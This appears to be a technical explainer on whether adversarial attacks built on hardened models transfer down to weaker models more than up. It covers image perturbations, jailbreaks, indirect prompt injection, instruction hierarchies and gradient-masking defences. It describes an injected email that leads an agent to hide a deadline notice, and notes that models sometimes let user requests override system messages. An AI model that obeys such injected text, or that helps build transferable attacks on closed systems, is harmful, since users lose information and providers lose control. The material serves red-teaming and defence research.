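# Do attacks found on robust models transfer down to weaker models more than up?

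## Adversarial attacks, hardened models and transfer

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. The failure may be a wrong label on a photograph, an answer that a chatbot's developer told it to withhold, or an action that an AI agent's user never asked for. Such attacks often work on other models too, which researchers call transfer. The attacker builds the attack on a source model and then tries it on a target model. A hardened model is one trained to resist attacks.

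### Three kinds of attack

The best-known adversarial image is a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014). The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label to "gibbon" with high confidence, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) recounts.

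The attacker has to keep the change small, since anyone can make a classifier say "gibbon" by pasting in a gibbon. The usual rule is

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The attacked image $x'$ is the original image $x$ plus a perturbation $\delta$, and no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. Goodfellow's method computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the network's error. It then changes every value by the full $\epsilon$ in a single step, in the direction that increases the error. A stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

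The equivalent for chat models is a jailbreak, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as a prompt that the user writes to get round the restrictions on what the model may output. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), includes a harmless example: a developer gives a maths tutoring model the solution to a problem and tells it to offer only hints, and the user tries to get the answer out of it. Text has no natural counterpart to the pixel budget, and a successful jailbreak is harder to establish than a wrong label. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines success through a judge, which may be another language model. The attacker rewrites a request that the model would refuse, and the judge decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The judge's errors therefore affect the attack success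 rate (ASR), the share of attempts that make the model fail in the intended way.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An agent is a language model with tools, such as access to a mailbox or a code repository. NIST explains that the attack is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark a deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline if the attack works.

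### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients on it directly. Most attackers of commercial systems don't have the weights and can only send inputs and look at outputs. In a query-based attack, the attacker builds the attack by trial and error on the target itself. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. However, a provider can log queries, cap them and ban the account.

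A transfer attack avoids most of this. The attacker builds the attack on a surrogate, a different model that they can inspect, and sends only the finished attack to the target, which they cannot inspect. The target's provider therefore doesn't see the search that produced the attack.

Early researchers were surprised that adversarial attacks transfer between models at all. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a relatively large fraction of their adversarial images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights. Many also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. NIST notes that because some jailbreaks transfer between language models, attackers can use a model with downloadable weights as a practical route to attacking closed systems that outsiders can reach only through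 an interface.

### How developers harden models

For image classifiers the standard method is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

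In the inner part, the attacker takes an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for the perturbation $\delta$, within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that maximizes the network's loss $L$ (its measure of error). In the outer part, the developer adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice, the training program alternates between attacking the current network with PGD and updating the weights on the attacked images.

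Mądry and colleagues tested transfer to a hardened network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an attack budget of 8/255. The network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step white-box PGD attack. When they built the same attack on a separately trained hardened copy and transferred it, accuracy was 64.2%. When they built it on an undefended copy, accuracy was 86.0%. Attacks from the hardened source therefore did far more damage than attacks from the undefended one, which had almost no effect. The experiment did not include attacks built on the hardened network and tried on the undefended one, so it cannot show whether attacks transfer down more than up.

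Chat models get their resistance to attacks in several layers. The first is safety training, in which developers take a model already trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on example answers and human preferences so that it declines certain requests. Developers can then train it on attacks as well. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. A second language model, without safety guardrails, wrote an attack, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini then received a reward for each response that kept to its instructions. The attacking model never changed, but its attacks grew harder to resist because it was refining them against a GPT-5-Mini that kept improving.

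In that training, GPT-5-Mini learned an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions. The system message from the model's provider comes first, then the application developer, then the user, and last the output of tools such as a search engine. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it is compatible with everything above it. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. The same ranking covers prompt injection, since the text of an email arrives as tool output and has no authority to give instructions.

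The training made attacks less successful but did not stop them. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the model before and after training, and the share of tasks on which they succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. When the researchers later trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise describes the instruction hierarchy as brittle in recent tests of proprietary models, which can give a user's request more weight than the system message it contradicts.

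Developers also put defences around the model, such as input and output filters, so a deployed product can be harder to attack than the model inside it. A transfer experiment on the model alone does not measure that added protection.

### Robust against what?

A claim that one model is more robust than another is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of attack and the attack budget. Changing either can change how the models rank.

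An attacker's budget can be measured by the size of the perturbation or by the effort spent on the attack. The hardened networks of Mądry and colleagues resisted perturbations as large as those used in training, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations were slightly larger. Effort also mattered. The MNIST network classified 93.2% of images correctly under a PGD attack of 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% when the attack ran for 100 steps from 20 starting points. The human attackers of GPT-5-Mini succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but in only 1.5% of individual attempts, because they made about 33 attempts per task.

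The kind of attack matters at least as much. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 language models acting as agents. Direct attacks by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect injections 27.1%. With one query, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. With ten, most came close to 100%, so comparing two agents at one query could give quite a different result from comparing them at ten.

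Even a single attack method can mislead if the measure is badly chosen. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested 18 image classifiers with several attacks, including one that counts as successful only if the network is wrong by a fixed wide margin. Measured by the smallest change needed to fool it, one small network, a version of MobileNet, was among the most vulnerable of the 18. But this attack almost never succeeded against it, because the margin was harder to reach on the scale of that network's outputs. The success rate alone would therefore make the network seem very robust.

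### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers usually present transfer results as a transfer matrix, a table with source models as rows, target models as columns and a transfer rate in each cell. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a researcher builds 100 attacks on each of three models and tries every attack on all three.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Undefended | Lightly hardened | Strongly hardened |
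|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95 | 30 | 5 |
| Lightly hardened | 70 | 60 | 15 |
| Strongly hardened | 40 | 35 | 25 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds each model's failure rate under attacks built on itself: 95, 60 and 25. The other cells measure transfer. Each row shows how well attacks built on one model work, and each column shows how easily one model fails under attack. Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal show transfer in opposite directions between the same two models. In this matrix, attacks transfer downward, from a more robust source to a less robust target, more than upward. Of the attacks built on the strongly hardened model, 40 work on the undefended one, while 5 of those built on the undefended model work on the strongly hardened one.

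The strongly hardened model is not necessarily the best source of attacks. In this example, 70 of the 100 attacks developed on the lightly hardened model succeed against an undefended target, compared with 40 of the 100 developed on the strongly hardened model. These figures include attacks that failed on the model they were developed on, and counting only those that succeeded there would give different results.

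Transfer matrices measured on real models were asymmetric even before they included hardened models. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed single patterns that fool a network on most images, and tried each pattern on six ordinary classifiers. The patterns from one of them, VGG-19, fooled every other network more than 53% of the time. Su and colleagues then measured transfer for 306 source-target pairs among 18 classifiers, none of them hardened, counting all attacks as in the invented example. Attacks built on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but attacks built on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. Su and colleagues suggest that the VGG networks make good sources because the later networks developed from their plain design.

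Hardening is therefore not the only cause of asymmetry. A difference in robustness may still have contributed, since fooling VGG-16 took larger perturbations than fooling Inception-v2. But AlexNet, an older network, was the most robust of the 18 models by that measure, while attacks made on the VGG models transferred best. When an experiment compares a hardened model with an undefended one of a different design, researchers can easily mistake an effect of the design for an effect of the hardening.

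### The question

In an early result, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, whose work Wiyatno and colleagues review, found that attacks strong enough to beat a defended image classifier transferred less well than attacks on undefended ones, perhaps because they had become too specific to the defence. This is evidence against the idea that whatever defeats a strong defence should defeat a weak one. If that idea were right, attacks should transfer better from hardened models to weaker ones than the other way round, and hardened models would be the better place to search for attacks.

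Red-teamers attack a model on its developer's behalf so that the developer can fix the flaws they find. The answer matters to them because their time is limited. If attacks transfer well downward, the ones they find on the most resistant model can also be used to test all the others. If not, they need to search for attacks on each model separately.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attack it in private for as long as they like. If hardened models make better surrogates for closed commercial systems than undefended models do, then a developer who hardens an open-weight model before release protects its users but also gives attackers a better tool for developing attacks on those closed systems.

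## Three comparisons that are called asymmetry

Researchers use the word "asymmetry" for three comparisons, and the same results can favour the robust model in one and the weaker model in another. Let A be a weak model, B a robust model and C a third model that an attacker wants to break.

The direction comparison involves only A and B, and tests whether attacks transfer down from B to A more often than up from A to B. The per-success comparison always uses C as the target, and tests whether attacks that beat B also beat C more often than attacks that beat A do. The yield comparison also uses C as the target, but measures whether an attacker with the same number of attempts gets more working attacks on C by practising on A or on B.

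The direction comparison changes both the source and the target, while the per-success and yield comparisons change only the source. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) uses "transmissibility" to summarise a model's row in the transfer matrix, where it is the source, and "receivability" to summarise its column, where it is the target. A robust model has low receivability almost by definition, which alone can make the upward rate lower than the downward one, even if the robust model is no better as a source. An attacker can choose only the source, as *TREND* (2020) points out, and so wants the model whose row has the highest average.

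### How researchers count transfer

The most popular measure is the per-success transfer rate, according to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023). If 200 attacks fool the source and 50 of those also fool the target, the rate is 25%. A per-attempt transfer rate is instead the share of all attacks built on the source that fool the target, including those that failed to fool the source.

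Su and colleagues counted per attempt, and so does *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which includes only fake images that the target detector recognised before the attack. This restriction keeps the target's ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful attacks. It also gives each target its own set of images, so transfer in the two directions between a pair of detectors can be measured on different images.

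*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for counting per success. It rejects the joint share, meaning the share of all attempts that fool both models, because that share depends on how well the attack performs on the source, which makes transfer hard to compare between settings. The objection is fair if the goal is to study transfer by itself. For an attacker with limited time, though, how often the attack works on the source also matters, and the joint share is exactly what they get if they work on that source and keep only the successes. The per-success rate is also affected by more than transfer, because it rises when the target is weak. That does no harm while the target stays the same, but the target changes in the direction comparison.

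### One pool of attacks, two directions

Suppose a researcher tries the same pool of attacks on A and B. Let $P(A)$ be the share that beat A, $P(B)$ the share that beat B, and $P(A\cap B)$ the share that beat both. The downward rate $P(A\mid B)$ is the share of B's attackers' successes that also beat A, and the upward rate $P(B\mid A)$ is the reverse:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(B)},\qquad P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(A)}$$

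Both rates have the same numerator, since an attack that beats both models counts as a transfer in either direction. Dividing one by the other cancels it:

$$\frac{P(A\mid B)}{P(B\mid A)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If A fails ten times as often as B, the downward rate is ten times the upward rate. This holds for any amount of overlap, as long as at least one attack beats both models, and even if success on one model is unrelated to success on the other. Suppose half of all attacks beat A, one in a hundred beats B, and the two are unrelated. Then half of the attacks that beat B also beat A, while one in a hundred of those that beat A also beats B. This gap comes only from how often each model fails.

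So on a shared pool, the direction comparison always favours the downward direction when A is weaker, and its size adds nothing to the two attack success rates that the researcher already had. What the researcher can still learn is whether the two models fail on the same attacks more than chance would predict. One measure of this is the lift:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{P(A\mid B)}{P(A)}=\frac{P(B\mid A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

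A lift of 1 means that attacks that succeed against B are as likely to succeed against A as attacks in general. A lift of 2 means they are twice as likely. The lift is the same in both directions, so it can't show that attacks transfer down to weaker models more than up to stronger ones.

The same problem arises in research comparing the mistakes of vision models with those of people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) finds that the raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy" and corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance. The corrected score is zero when models and people make their errors independently.

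### Ten thousand attacks

An invented example shows how the three comparisons can give different results. A researcher has 10,000 attacks, including 9,000 common tricks and 1,000 strong attacks. Common tricks beat model A 50% of the time and model B 0.5% of the time. Strong attacks beat model A 90% of the time and model B 50% of the time. Within each kind, success on one model is independent of success on another.

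A total of 5,400 attacks work on A: 4,500 common tricks and 900 strong attacks. A total of 545 work on B: 45 common tricks and 500 strong attacks. About 472 attacks work on both. The downward rate is 472 out of 545, or 86.7%, and the upward rate is 472 out of 5,400, or 8.75%. The downward rate is 9.9 times the upward rate, which is also the ratio of 5,400 to 545.

Let C be a second weak model with the same failure rates as A. Attacks that beat B succeed against C 86.7% of the time, and attacks that beat A do so 56.7% of the time. The difference comes from the share of strong attacks in each group, which is 92% for attacks that beat B and 17% for attacks that beat A, compared with 10% in the whole pool. C's weakness doesn't explain the difference, because C is the target in both cases.

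The yield comparison, by contrast, favors A. Of the 10,000 attempts, about 472 beat both B and C, while 3,060 beat both A and C. Only 545 attacks beat B, so B would have yielded fewer working attacks on C than A did even if all of them had transferred.

To check which of these results depend on strong attacks, keep the totals of 5,400 and 545 but make success on each model independent across the whole pool:

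| | Common and strong attacks | Independent successes |
|---|---|---|
| Downward rate, B to A | 86.7% | 54% |
| Upward rate, A to B | 8.75% | 5.45% |
| Lift between A and B | 1.61 | 1 |
| Attacks that beat B: success rate on C | 86.7% | 54% |
| Attacks that beat A: success rate on C | 56.7% | 54% |
| Working attacks on C from B, per 10,000 attempts | 472 | 294 |
| Working attacks on C from A, per 10,000 attempts | 3,060 | 2,916 |

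The direction comparison still favours downward transfer by the same factor of 9.9, even though the attacker now learns nothing about C from practising on B. The per-success difference disappears. The per-success comparison is therefore the right one for testing whether hardened models let through better attacks, since the direction comparison has the same result in both worlds.

In the version with strong attacks, attacks found on B transfer to C more often than attacks found on A, but they take more attempts to find. To get 100 working attacks on C, an attacker using B needs about 2,100 attempts on B and then 115 on C. An attacker using A needs about 330 attempts on A and then 176 on C. B is the better choice only if avoiding attempts on C matters enough to justify the extra attempts on B, for example because C's provider bans accounts.

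The trade-off shifts when the target is robust. Suppose the attacker wants to break D, a second robust model with the same failure rates as B. Attacks that beat B work on D 46% of the time, compared with 8.75% for attacks that beat A. A still yields more working attacks per 10,000 attempts on the source, 472 compared with 250. But to get 100 working attacks, the attacker has to send D more than 1,100 attacks found on A, or only about 220 found on B. Using B takes roughly twice as many attempts on the source.

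### Where the overlap comes from

The split into common and strong attacks is a simplification, but all that the result requires is that some attacks are more likely than others to succeed on both models. Let $a$ and $b$ be an attack's chances of beating A and B, and suppose that for any given attack the two outcomes are independent. Then

$$P(A\cap B)=P(A)\,P(B)+\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

When the attacks that are more likely to beat A are also more likely to beat B, the covariance is positive and the lift is above 1. Item response theory replaces the two kinds with a continuous scale of difficulty. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fit it to safety tests in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*.

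Software engineers worked this out decades ago, when they tried to make systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would rarely fail together. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that such versions fail together more often than independence would predict. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, and that the problem gets worse as the difficulty varies more. In a later version of Eckhardt and Lee's model, teams that used different development methods had fewer joint failures. By analogy, two models hardened in different ways may share fewer weaknesses than two hardened in the same way, and a robust source may then be a poor guide to a robust target.

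C's own failure rate is the same whichever source the attacker uses, so B has the better per-success rate exactly when the lift between B and C is larger than the lift between A and C. In the example, these lifts are 1.61 and 1.05. This order isn't guaranteed for real models. If A and C come from the same developer and B comes from another, the lift between A and C may well be larger.

### Filtering and searching

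In the example, the attacker tries a fixed pool of attacks on a source and keeps those that work, so the choice of source affects which attacks survive but not what they contain. In many experiments, the attacker instead searches for an attack, using the source's gradients or responses to build it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran both kinds of experiment. They call jailbreaks from a fixed set passive and jailbreaks that they optimised on the source active.

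When the attacker searches for attacks on each source model separately, each source has its own pool of attacks. The attacks that transfer up from A are not the same ones that transfer down from B, so the two transfer rates no longer share a numerator, and the ratio of failure rates no longer determines their ratio. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used this setup, running nine attack methods separately on each of several defended image classifiers. In such an experiment, the difference between directions could be larger or smaller than the failure rates suggest, and upward transfer could even exceed downward transfer.

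Searching can also reverse the yield comparison. Suppose an attacker who searches against B keeps revising the common tricks that fail, and finishes with 5,000 common tricks and 5,000 strong attacks. An attacker who searches against A succeeds so easily that the mix stays at 9,000 common tricks and 1,000 strong attacks. If both send C only the attacks that beat their source, A still gives more working attacks, 3,060 against about 2,260. If both send everything, B gives 7,000 and A gives 5,400. An attack can fail on a hardened source and still be strong enough for a weak target, but a per-success rate always leaves such attacks out. A researcher who discards them may therefore conclude that the weak source is better when the hardened one is.

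Human attackers further complicate the comparison because they learn. Dziemian and colleagues report a "clear asymmetry" in the per-success matrix from their prompt-injection contest, but participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. They warn that this may inflate transfer. An attack found on B may succeed on A because the attacker had already learned what works on A.

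Even with a fixed pool, the identity applies only if "success" means the same thing when a model is the source as when it is the target. Angell and colleagues tried 10,329 prompts on 20 chat models and collected ten responses to each. When a model was the source, they kept prompts whose average score over the ten responses passed a threshold. When it was the target, they used the highest of the ten scores. A prompt that gets a fully harmful answer once in ten tries therefore scores 0.1 on the source and 1 on the target. These definitions are reasonable for modeling an attacker who picks reliable attacks and tries each several times, but the resulting rates can't be used in the formula above.

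### What a clean test needs

A fair comparison requires equal effort in searching for attacks on each source and in trying them on each target. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how badly unequal effort can mislead, using an earlier study which reported that one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The first method had 392 chances per request and the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A transfer experiment has the same problem if researchers make hundreds of attempts on the hardened source because it is difficult, and only a handful on the weak one.

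The researchers also need a shared pool of attacks. In a filtering experiment, they would try the same attacks on every source. In a search, they would start from the same attacks for every source, use the same method and budget, and then try every finished attack on the same targets, including attacks that failed on their source. With both experiments, they could tell whether a hardened model helps because it screens out weak attacks or because working against it produces stronger ones.

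Chat models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some attacks beat their source model by luck and researchers need repeated trials. If the percentages in the example describe luck on each try, only 46% of the 545 attacks that beat B would beat it again on a second try. Requiring repeated success also makes a weak model a stricter filter. Attacks that beat A five times out of five would beat C 77% of the time, up from 56.7% for attacks that beat A once. Part of a robust source's advantage may therefore come from testing attacks too leniently on the weak source, and more tries there would remove that part.

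Comparing hardened and undefended models requires several copies of each source model, trained from different random starting weights, as well as repeated attacks. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogate image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Among attacks that fooled at least one target from at least one surrogate, results from the two surrogates agreed only 27% of the time, and 14% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. With only one hardened and one undefended model, a researcher can't separate the effect of hardening from the effect of the starting weights.

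Every source should also face the same tasks. In the example, the 1,000 "strong attacks" could instead be ordinary attacks on easy tasks, such as requests that most models half-answer anyway. Attacks would then succeed on B mainly for the easy tasks, and they would succeed on C for those tasks too, so attacks from B would look powerful only because their tasks were easy. This is a realistic worry. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time without a jailbreak, depending on the model, and found that many of them broke no reasonable reading of the providers' rules. Comparing sources task by task removes the problem, though a robust source may have too few successes on the hard tasks for a useful comparison.

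The judge can distort the result too. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which half of the attacks succeed on each of two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successes on one model and counts more failures as successes on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Holding the target fixed reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because some kinds of attack produce garbled answers that a judge is more likely to count as successes. The experiment also can't rank the sources if they all reach 100% on the target, and *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* reports transfer rates of 100% for many models at a budget of 8/255.

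## Early defences that attacks on undefended models broke

To compare upward and downward transfer, researchers must know which model is more robust, and they have often been wrong about that. Several early defences for image classifiers stopped almost every direct attack but failed against attacks built on undefended classifiers. In most cases the defended classifier was hardly more robust than the undefended one, so these attacks only appeared to transfer upward.

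### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known case. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the defence cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%.

The method changes the last layer of a classifier, the softmax, which turns a raw score $z_i$ for each class into a probability. Distillation adds a temperature $T$:

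$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly across classes. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A new network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the developer sets the temperature back to 1.

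That final change stops the attacks. In training, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual. At a temperature of 1, the softmax no longer shrinks them. If an ordinary network would put the right class 10 points ahead of the runner-up, the distilled one puts it about 1,000 points ahead. The runner-up's probability is then around $e^{-1000}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient usually rounds to zero too, which leaves gradient-based attacks without a direction in which to change the input.

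Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that distilled networks were still vulnerable. An attacker can divide the scores by $T$ again, which restores the gradient for some of the older attacks. Their own attack uses the raw scores and skips the softmax, and it succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation only increased the average change the attack needed, measured as Euclidean distance, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

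### The second break, by transfer

Carlini and Wagner then broke distillation again without touching the distilled network's gradients. They built attacks on an ordinary network and transferred them. Their attack looks for the smallest change that brings this quantity down to its minimum:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the source network's raw score for class $i$, and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops as soon as the source scores $t$ highest, while with $\kappa = 20$ it continues until $t$ leads every other class by 20 points. A higher $\kappa$ therefore makes the source misclassify the input with more confidence.

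They first measured transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data. The success rate rose roughly linearly as $\kappa$ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they replaced the target with a distilled network, attacks still transferred, but success reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

In both experiments $\kappa$ is a margin on the undefended source, so the two figures are comparable, and distillation did make transfer harder. The attacker could compensate by raising $\kappa$, but a larger margin generally requires a larger change to the image. The experiment set no fixed perturbation budget, so we don't know how many of the attacks at $\kappa = 40$ would have fitted within a strict limit.

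Carlini and Wagner concluded from this that an effective defence must stop attacks from transferring from easily attacked models, because otherwise an attacker never has to attack the hardened model directly. They urged developers to test this with high-confidence attacks built on an undefended network.

### Training that hides the gradient

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) found the same weakness in distillation and introduced the term gradient masking for defences of this type. A masked model has no useful gradient to follow, but the images that fool it still exist, and an attacker can find them by attacking another model whose gradient is intact.

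Adversarial training can also mask gradients, without the developer intending it. Suppose a developer trains a network on single-step attacks:

1. The training program uses the gradient at the original image to build a single-step attack.
2. It then adjusts the network to label the resulting image correctly.
3. The network can achieve this by becoming robust to every change within the budget. It can also achieve it by developing sharp bends in its error surface close to the image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction.
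4. In the latter case, the single step produces a harmless image. The network labels it correctly, and the training loss falls just as it would for a robust network.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found this effect in two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had hardened for *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The other was an Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues hardened in the same way. The table gives the percentage of images each network mislabelled, with a budget of 16/256.

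| Network | No attack | Direct single-step attack | Single-step attack built on undefended Inception v4 | Direct attack with a random step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 |
| Inception v3, hardened | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, hardened | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 |

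The direct attack did more damage than the transferred one on the undefended networks, but less on the hardened networks. It raised the hardened Inception v3's error rate by less than 5 percentage points, while the attack transferred from Inception v4 raised it by 14.

For the last column, Tramèr and colleagues repaired the attack by moving the image a small random distance before computing the gradient, which took the image out of the bent region. The error rate of the hardened Inception v3 rose to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for an attack that followed the gradient for two steps, so the gradient next to the image was less useful than a random direction. That gradient hadn't vanished as it does in distillation and was larger on average than in the undefended network, but it pointed the wrong way.

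Attacks built on networks with masked gradients also transferred poorly. Attacks built on the hardened Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for attacks built on the undefended Inception v3. Direction made little difference between the two versions of Inception v3, with an error rate of 36.4% for attacks from the hardened version on the undefended one and 35.6% for the reverse. All these attacks took a single step using the source's own gradient, so a source with a bad gradient produced weak attacks on every target.

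An experiment on MNIST supports this explanation. While hardening one network, Tramèr and colleagues randomly removed some pixels from its training images, which varied the attacks it saw. Its error rate was 11.6% under the direct attack and at most 8.9% under transferred single-step attacks. When they trained it without removing pixels, its error rate under the direct attack fell to 4.3%, but its maximum under transferred attacks rose to 17.9%.

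Their remedy was to also train on attacks built on other, fixed networks. Training can't weaken those attacks by changing the error surface of the network being trained. For Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate under any of their transferred attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%.

### A test for apparent hardening

A white-box attacker can also run any transfer attack, so the best white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack. If attacks found on an undefended model beat white-box attacks on a defended one, the white-box attacks have missed weaknesses, and the defence probably only appears to work.

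In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed this among the signs of masked gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They then broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using attacks designed to get around the masking.

The original results for thermometer encoding, one of those defences, already contained a warning sign. The defence converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which leaves no smooth gradient, and its developers combined it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled 80% of images correctly under their direct attack, but only 67% under attacks transferred from a network with ordinary adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when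 computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker.

This test still exposes weaknesses in new defences. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that combines predictions from several of its layers using an unusual ranking rule. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept 54.0% accuracy under direct PGD. The researchers then replaced the ranking rule with a plain average, built the attack on that version and transferred it to the original. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, and improving the attack further lowered it to 11.3%. The first version of the study exaggerated the drop because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget.

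*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends generating transfer attacks on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence. It also recommends trying a strong adversarially trained model as the source, and comparing attacks image by image, since averages can hide cases where only the transferred attack works. The guide describes its checks as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

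Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on attacks made against other networks. The trained networks resisted transferred attacks well, but direct attacks with a random first step still worked about as well as before, so resistance to transfer is not enough to establish robustness. A transferred attack that slightly outperforms a direct one can also be a false alarm. Mądry and colleagues found that one undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 4.1% accuracy under direct seven-step PGD and 0.0% under the same attack transferred from an undefended copy. The direct attack had fallen slightly short of what was possible.

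### Networks hardened with a stronger attack

The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues behave quite differently. The paper's main experiment covered only attacks on the PGD-trained network, but an appendix gives results in both directions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. All the networks have the same design, and each target started from different random weights than its source.

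| Source ↓ / Target → | Undefended | Trained on single-step attacks | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Undefended | 0.0% | 56.5% | 86.0% |
| Trained on single-step attacks | 51.3% | 0.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained on PGD | 79.7% | 71.6% | 64.2% |
| Direct attack on the target | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The network trained on single-step attacks is another case of masking. It labelled 95.1% of images correctly under a direct single-step attack, compared with 90.3% of clean images. Kurakin and colleagues had explained that this happens because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network can learn to recover the label from the perturbation. A single-step attack computed on an undefended copy cut accuracy to 53.7%, and direct PGD cut it to zero.

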